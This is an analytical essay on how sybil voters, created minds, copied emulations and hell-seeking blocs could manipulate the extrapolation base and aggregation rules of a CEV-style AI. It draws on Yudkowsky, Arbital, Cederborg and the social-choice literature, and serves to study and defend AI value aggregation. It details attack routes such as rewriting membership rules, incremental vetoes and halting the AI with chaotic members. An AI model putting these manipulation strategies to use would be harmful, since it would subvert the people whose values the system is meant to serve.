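Suppose 1,000 people vote and 100 are sybils, so the proposal needs more than 550 votes. If all the sybils support it, it still needs more than 450 of the 900 genuine voters, a majority of them. If all the sybils oppose it, it needs more than 550 of the 900, or about 61%. The next table gives the same figures for other shares of sybils.

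| Share of sybils | Majority required | Genuine support needed if every sybil opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 93% |
| One third | over 67% | impossible |

Sybils can therefore still block a change that most genuine voters want, but they can't force through one that most genuine voters oppose. This guarantee is weaker than false-name-proofness, and the rule isn't neutral, so Conitzer's result doesn't apply. If the true share of sybils exceeds the limit the designer assumed, the protection weakens gradually. For example, if the designer allows for 10% sybils and the true share is 20%, a proposal backed by all the sybils needs the support of only 44% of genuine voters.

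Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating σ by inspecting a random sample of voters and adding a margin of safety. If 50 of 1,000 sampled voters are sybils, the estimate is 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This works only if the inspector can identify sybils and the manipulator can't add more after the inspection.

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gets the same result for a single proposal by adding virtual votes for the status quo. In the example above, a designer would add 100 virtual votes, one for each possible sybil, and apply simple majority rule. The proposal again needs more than 550 votes, now out of 1,100. The same method works for choosing a number, such as an interest rate, with the median in place of majority rule.

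They also allow for genuine voters who don't vote. Let μ be the share of such people on the whole list, which includes the sybils. In the worst case all of them oppose the proposal, so the number of votes it needs is the same as if everyone had voted. With 1,000 people on the list, 100 sybils and 200 genuine voters absent, the proposal still needs more than 550 votes. If all the sybils oppose it, these must come from the remaining 700 genuine voters, which means about 79% of them. In general, safety and liveness are both possible only if 3σ + 2μ is less than 1, and Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. (They give 10% sybils and 35% absent as a case that works, but the sum is then exactly 1. There are 550 genuine votes available, and the proposal needs more than 550.)

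If the active genuine voters are a random sample of all genuine voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. In the example with 200 absent, the proposal then needs only 451 votes, one more than the total of all the sybils and half of the 700 active genuine voters.

An AI that extrapolates everybody has no problem with turnout, but it may be unable to work out what some people would want, and they would be equivalent to absent voters. Infants and members of uncontacted tribes might be especially hard to extrapolate, and there is little reason to expect their preferences to divide in the same proportions as everyone else's. The stricter condition therefore seems safer.

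### Checking who is a separate person

Another approach is to keep sybils off the list instead of tolerating them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites John Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. An extrapolation base could have such an authority, since somebody has to decide who is a member, but a manipulator who gained control of it could add anyone.

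Systems without an authority often use trust graphs, which record who knows or vouches for whom. Programs such as SybilGuard and SybilRank start from accounts known to be honest and follow short random paths along these links. If one link in 1,000 leads from an honest account to a sybil, a path of ten steps has about a 1% chance of reaching a sybil. Creating a million more sybils behind the same few links doesn't increase that chance.

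Detection methods based on social ties assume that honest accounts are well connected to each other and have few links to sybils. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) tested this assumption on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most sybils didn't fit it. Those with links to other sybils formed 7,094 separate groups. The methods require a group to have more links inside it than to ordinary users, and none of these groups did. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) adds that the methods can find only large clusters of sybils and that they require everyone to disclose their social ties.

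Proof of personhood checks each participant directly. At a "pseudonym party", everyone attends in person at the same time and receives one token, which works because nobody can be in two places at once. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that let people show online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer checks that each applicant is a person who doesn't already have one. The protection therefore depends on how reliable the issuer's check is and how well it resists bribery or theft. Anyone who can't get a credential loses their vote.

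*TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes a proposal to use the European Union's digital identity wallet for voting, which could strongly guarantee that each account belongs to a real person. But it reports that nobody has yet adopted proof of personhood on a large scale. It also discusses making new identities expensive, which discourages large attacks without requiring people to identify themselves.

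Digital minds are harder to check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that biometric tests and social graphs don't work for AI agents, which have no body to measure and cost almost nothing to copy. It suggests identifying agents by features of the underlying model, statements from their operators, or a deposit each must pay, but no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. If an extrapolation base admitted digital minds, its designers would need some such test before they could estimate σ or put a price on extra votes.

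Duplicates should be less of a problem with human members than they are online, because an AI that models each person's mind would probably notice if two entries on its list belonged to the same person.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous choice or coin toss | Nothing about the number or cost of sybils | Gains from voting more than once | Almost all influence of numbers |
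| Price on extra votes | A known minimum cost for everyone | Extra votes that cost less than they gain | Certainty in close votes, and in most others if supporters share costs |
| Fixed point on a line | Single-peaked preferences | Gains from voting more than once | Almost all influence of numbers |
| Larger majority for change | A known limit on sybils, below one third | Changes that most genuine voters oppose | Some changes that most genuine voters want |
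| Trust graphs | Few links between honest accounts and sybils | Large clusters of sybils | Privacy of social ties |
| Personhood credentials | An honest issuer and a reliable check | Several votes by one person | Votes of people without a credential |

All six approaches treat the extra voter as a fake whose preferences shouldn't count. But a child born because a manipulator wanted another supporter would qualify for a personhood credential like anyone else. If the AI counts such children as genuine members, they don't increase σ, and the larger majority protects against them only as much as any other supermajority would.

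## What the model shows about coherent extrapolated volition, and where it does not fit

So far a voting rule has stood in for whatever method CEV would use to combine extrapolated volitions. The 2004 paper contains some rules for this step, which consider how strongly people want things as well as how many people want them. This gives a manipulator options that an ordinary election doesn't.

### Strong wishes and easy objections

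Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement to offset it. Coherence rises if more people agree, or if supporters feel more strongly or hold a more settled philosophy, and it falls if more people disagree. A volition counts for less if it is muddled or spread. A muddled volition contradicts itself, like that of somebody who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. A spread volition is one the AI can't predict, for example if there is a 30% chance that somebody will want a banana tomorrow. So a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%.

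For 10% to balance 60%, each member of the minority must count as much as six members of the majority. At that rate, 800 million newcomers with intense, settled wishes could offset 4.8 billion ordinary members. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much more a strong wish should count than a weak one, or set an upper limit on strength. Without a limit, a manipulator could create a few minds with overwhelmingly strong wishes instead of many ordinary ones. Most people have mixed feelings about most things, but a mind could be designed without them, so a rule meant to protect passionate minorities would favour designed minds over everyone else.

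One repair is to give each member the same fixed amount of influence and let them decide where to use it. Arbital suggests something similar, based on Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a party that cares a lot about one decision can use much of its limited influence on it. Even a small minority of vegans could then protect animals, because hardly anyone else would strongly want to hurt animals.

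But if an AI has 100 decisions to make and existing members spread their influence evenly, a newcomer who cares about only one decision has 100 times an existing member's influence on it. Eighty million such newcomers could match the whole existing base on that decision. Existing members could move more of their influence to it, but they would have less left for the other 99.

Yudkowsky also wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create. Like the high thresholds in the section on supermajorities, this helps anyone who adds blockers. The AI would need little agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures, but a lot to steer humanity into one. Warnings from people's distant future selves also lose less weight than their requests do. If those selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably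 should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

This rule may allow an attack in small steps. Say there are ten possible futures and a manipulator wants the tenth. Steering humanity there would take wide agreement, but each of the other nine covers only a narrow range of outcomes, so a much smaller bloc might get the AI to rule them out one at a time. To prevent this, the AI would have to judge prohibitions by their combined effect, but the 2004 rules do not mention doing so.

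A manipulator who only wants to stop the AI may not need newcomers who agree with each other. When volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down. Adding enough unpredictable members could therefore halt it, although it would probably take fewer clear objectors.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky calls all these rules provisional. He had come to think that they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, because people required to compromise on everything would also have to compromise on whether to drop that requirement. He suggests that a sufficiently strong win should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure. The rules might still suit a later stage, or the first one if they don't get in the way.

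This change makes the first round much more valuable to a manipulator. A large enough bloc of newcomers could now rewrite the rules, including the rule about who belongs, whereas under the original rules a bloc could win only some influence over what the AI does.

### Who belongs at the start

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2020 that the designers of an AI like this cannot leave three choices to the AI: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them). The AI can't ask the members who should be a member until somebody has named the first ones. CEV lets its members revise all three choices later, but it still needs a first answer to each. Yudkowsky accepts this, and remarks that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

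The theory of election control deals with attacks on who gets counted, and is little help in analyzing a manipulator who tampers with how the AI reads people's minds.

Yudkowsky would give standing to humanity as it exists today. Its majority volition could then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and could also decide to exclude people. He calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would be selfish on reflection and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He won't rule this out with a list of rights, because he thinks that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. Arbital suggests that this person might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond that answer.

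If members can expel each other, the threshold for changing the membership limits every other threshold. Suppose an AI needs 90% support to act but only a simple majority to expel members. Then 51% of the base can expel the other 49% and pass whatever they like unanimously. Requiring 90% for expulsions as well is better, but repeated expulsions can still weaken the protection. If 90% expel the other 10%, a group that made up 81% of the original base is now 90% of what remains, and can act without the rest or expel them too. Extrapolated members would presumably foresee this, and those likely to be expelled next might refuse to join the first expulsion.

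Arbital gives three arguments against adding all mammals to the base:

- If mammals deserve a vote, people would realise this on reflection and their extrapolated volitions would grant it. If mammals don't, a designer who included them from the start would have built in a mistake.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. The article imagines them outvoting humans and choosing a world in which they become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
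- People who care about animals can spend their own influence on protecting them, which seems fairer to people who don't care.

The article concedes that the first two arguments would equally justify a base made up only of the people who built the AI, so the case for including everyone alive must depend mainly on the third. That argument is that living humans can support the project, tolerate it or fight it, and "everyone alive" is a boundary that people might settle on without negotiating. The dead cannot object to being left out, though a supermajority of the living can add the physicist Leo Szilard if it would be fair to include him.

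In the scenario with the animals, the programmers are the chair, and they lose control of the result by adding voters, though they mean well. But if animals are left out, they get only as much protection as humans would, on reflection, want to give them, and factory farming is a reason to worry that this would be too little.

A reader's comment on the article doubts that living humans are such an obvious choice. Rich people might prefer weights based on present influence, traditionalists might want to count everyone who ever lived, and parents of large families might want to count future generations. These proposals also differ in how easy they are to exploit:

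- Counting future generations rewards people for having more descendants.
- Weighting by influence makes poor newcomers almost harmless, but anyone who can get rich can buy votes.
- Counting the dead gives a base of over 100 billion people on the usual estimates, so each newcomer matters less, and killing people doesn't remove their votes. But whoever reconstructs the minds of the dead would control most of the electorate.

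Designers could also try several bases and keep the one whose result they like. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering if they are seeking a result that suits them especially well, but he would let them make about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. One alternative he mentions is extrapolating an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people, which would make the base consist entirely of created voters.

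### The contributors' vote and the fallback

Arbital proposes a four-step check for the case in which most people turn out to be selfish. Its example is a world where 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily let people own artificial minds as slaves.

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth but does not act on it.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. This second CEV can only approve or reject the first.
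3. If it rejects the first result, the AI starts again with all living humans. This time it discards every decision process that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate other people's volitions or care about their welfare.
4. The contributors' CEV approves or rejects this fallback. If it rejects it, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI also has to remove any worry about the check from everyone's extrapolation, so that the contributors' veto doesn't influence the first result. It has to remove the contributors' hopes of getting something better by voting no, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

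The contributors' vote gives a small group destructive control, since the group can stop a result but can't choose one. The fallback is control by deleting voters, with a moral test used to decide whom to delete.

A manipulator could gain a vote among the contributors by contributing. If weight depends on money and the contributors' CEV works like a weighted majority, anyone who provides more than half the funding holds the veto alone. Arbital suggests that weight might also depend on how much people did compared with what they could have done. This would limit rich donors' influence, but a created mind with almost no resources could give everything it had and earn a high weight at little cost to its creator.

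Whoever controls the veto can also trigger the deletion. The rule against strategic voting is meant to prevent this, but it removes only strategic reasons, so a created contributor who was sincerely horrified by the first result would still count.

The fallback is open to a manipulator whose created members pass the moral test. Suppose 90% of the eight billion existing members fail it, and the manipulator has added 500 million who care about other people's welfare but have an unusual idea of what it consists of. In the first round, the newcomers are about 6% of the base. After the deletion, 800 million of the original members remain, and the newcomers make up 38%. (This assumes that the AI removes selfish people entirely. The article would remove only the parts of a person's decision-making that fail the test, so the real effect might be smaller.)

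Arbital's defence of the fallback is that people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can't complain when others unilaterally exclude them. This may be a good reply to the selfish majority, but it doesn't help the unselfish members who now share the base with the newcomers.

### A base that votes on its own growth

If members can admit new members, they have to consider how the newcomers will vote on later admissions. Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998), in *Voting for Voters*, study this in a model of a club. The founders choose from a fixed list of candidates over a fixed number of rounds. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, newcomers can vote from the next round, and nobody leaves. In most of the examples, each member regards everyone else as a friend or an enemy. A round with a friend is worth 1, and a round with an enemy is worth slightly less than −1, say −(1 + ε).

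One example has two founders, two candidates called a and b, and two rounds. Both founders like a but not b, and a likes b. If a founder admits a in round one, a will admit b in round two.

| When a joins | Rounds with a | Rounds with b | Value to each founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2 | 1 | 2 − (1 + ε) = 1 − ε |
| Round two | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The founders therefore wait until the last round, when *a* can enjoy membership but will never get to vote. A promise from *a* not to admit *b* would help, but *a* would have no reason to keep it once inside. An AI that can read volitions might be able to check such promises, which human clubs can't do.

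Members may even vote for an enemy. In another example, a sole founder has five friends, each of whom has a friend the founder dislikes, and there are four rounds. If the founder admits only the five in round one, they bring in their own friends in round two. The founder can delay this by also admitting a particular enemy in round one. With that enemy present, the friends' friends would admit somebody the five dislike if they joined early, so the five wait until the last round to admit them. Ignoring ε, the founder scores 11 points this way, compared with 4 for admitting only the five friends in round one and 10 for waiting a round before admitting them.

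Barberà and colleagues also describe a cascade. Three founders have one, two and four friends among the candidates, and these friends would admit four more people. The third founder gains by inviting his or her four friends immediately. This will bring in three of the four additional people anyway, so the second founder has less to lose by inviting friends early, and then the first does too. The club grows from three members to 14, and the founders score −14, −10 and −2. If they had all waited until the last round, they would have scored −5, −3 and 1.

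CEV would need more than one vote to admit anyone, so the model's numbers don't apply to it. With a quota of one, a single created member could admit the whole pool, whereas under majority rule a manipulator would first need a majority. But the founders' reason for holding back a applies under any quota, because membership brings both a share in the benefits and a vote. If chimpanzees or digital minds could be protected without getting a vote, there would be less reason to keep them out. Arbital recommends roughly this for animals, and it leaves them dependent on the goodwill of those who vote.

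### Minds that can be copied

An emulation is a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person would. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010) points out that emulations are software, so people could copy them cheaply, and the copies would then lead different lives. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a similar future, where some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves.

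Thirty-three doublings would turn one emulation into about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive today. The main limit would be the hardware to run them.

Identity checks and sybil-resilient rules don't help if the copies are conscious. Each copy then has its own experiences and can be hurt separately, so excluding it requires a moral reason. One possible reason is that multiplying your own influence is unfair, but most people wouldn't accept that as a reason to disenfranchise the children of large families. A cut-off date, or a rule that divides one person's weight among all their copies, would weaken the incentive to copy but would also need a moral justification.

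Copies might also fail to vote together. Yudkowsky suggests that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Similarly, if a trillion copies of a tyrant each wanted to rule the world alone, their wishes would conflict. They would agree if each were content for any copy to rule, or if they wanted something impersonal, such as the spread of a religion.

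Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks superorganisms could increase the risk of overriding human values but might also help solve global coordination problems. In an extrapolation base, a superorganism would be an almost perfectly coherent bloc, and it could arise without anyone trying to rig the result.

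### Members who change their minds, and each other's

The theory of election control assumes that adding a voter leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. This assumption fails for CEV because reflection can turn both existing and newly created members of the extrapolation base against a cause. Someone raised from birth to obey a leader might drop that loyalty after learning how the leader arranged their upbringing.

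Newcomers might also change what existing members want. CEV is supposed to extrapolate what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", so the AI has to model how they would influence each other. If 1,000 newcomers would persuade one in a hundred of the eight billion existing members over a simulated lifetime, they would shift 80 million votes. Existing members could also persuade the newcomers, and would have many more chances to do so because there are far more of them.

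Newcomers probably wouldn't win by bringing better arguments, because in Arbital's version the AI extrapolates what people would want after considering all the arguments, whoever is in the base. Newcomers could still influence others through friendship, status and social pressure. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation may leave out social forces that people would not want to count, which might remove much of this influence.

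Extrapolation may also reduce the motive to tamper. Yudkowsky imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and fear making mistakes. They might agree to a base that includes everyone, even though only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, because they expect everyone to accept Islam on reflection. Sincere believers in a cause therefore have some reason to leave the base alone. The motive to interfere is stronger for people who expect to lose a fair extrapolation and for believers who doubt that the AI will extrapolate correctly.

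### Options that nobody has listed

An election starts with a list of candidates, but in CEV the AI would have to work out the options as well as choose among them. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would want a small set of background rules for the world rather than a plan for every life. Even 30 independent yes-or-no rules can be combined in about a billion ways. Which rules are worth considering depends on what the members want, so a new member might add a candidate as well as a vote.

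The count would also be approximate. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. He thinks this might be enough to act on. If the true figure is 80%, adding 100 million supporters to a base of eight billion raises it to about 80.2%. That is well inside the margin of error, so a small attack would probably make no difference.

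Imprecise measurement weakens the hardness results further. The exact cover in the Condorcet example gave c a lead of only one vote in each contest, which an AI couldn't detect if it can't measure support to within a percentage point. A manipulator would have to aim for a comfortable margin, and the hardness proofs for exact wins don't show that planning for such a margin is difficult.

### Bargaining instead of voting

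CEV's members might negotiate instead of only voting. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post by Thomas Cederborg, describes a version in which delegates for billions of extrapolated people bargain and vote on what the AI will do. Bostrom proposed such a parliament in 2009 for a different purpose, to help one person decide how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

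The parliamentary model still had gaps when *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* asked readers to help complete it. Delegates weren't supposed to blackmail each other, but nobody had fully specified what counted as blackmail. The model also had no rule for setting the agenda, although the order of votes can decide the result.

Any bargain also depends on what happens if the delegates can't agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, as Arbital describes it, each delegate then has a random chance of becoming dictator. Random dictatorship looked fairly safe as a voting rule, because adding 1% to the base gained only a 1% chance of winning. Cederborg objects that it is dangerous as a starting point for negotiations.

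In the example that Arbital gives, 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary member, hell is worth −100 and getting nothing is worth 0. Without a deal, an ordinary member can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would be better off giving the 1% every resource in the universe in exchange for not being harmed.

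A manipulator could exploit this by creating such people. If hell is H times as bad as heaven is good and the base has n ordinary members, the ordinary members' expected value without a deal falls to zero once there are n/H members who want hell. With eight billion ordinary members and H at 100, that takes 80 million such members. If hell is a million times as bad, 8,000 are enough. A ban on blackmail wouldn't stop them, because they want hell for its own sake and would create it even if nobody offered them anything.

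In a 2023 note added to Arbital's article, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and wrote that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

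The world as it would be without the AI seems a safer starting point, because people who want hell can't usually create it on their own. But if the deal must leave every member at least as well off as in that world, the AI again needs unanimity, and one member who sincerely thinks that any such AI is worse than none can block any deal.
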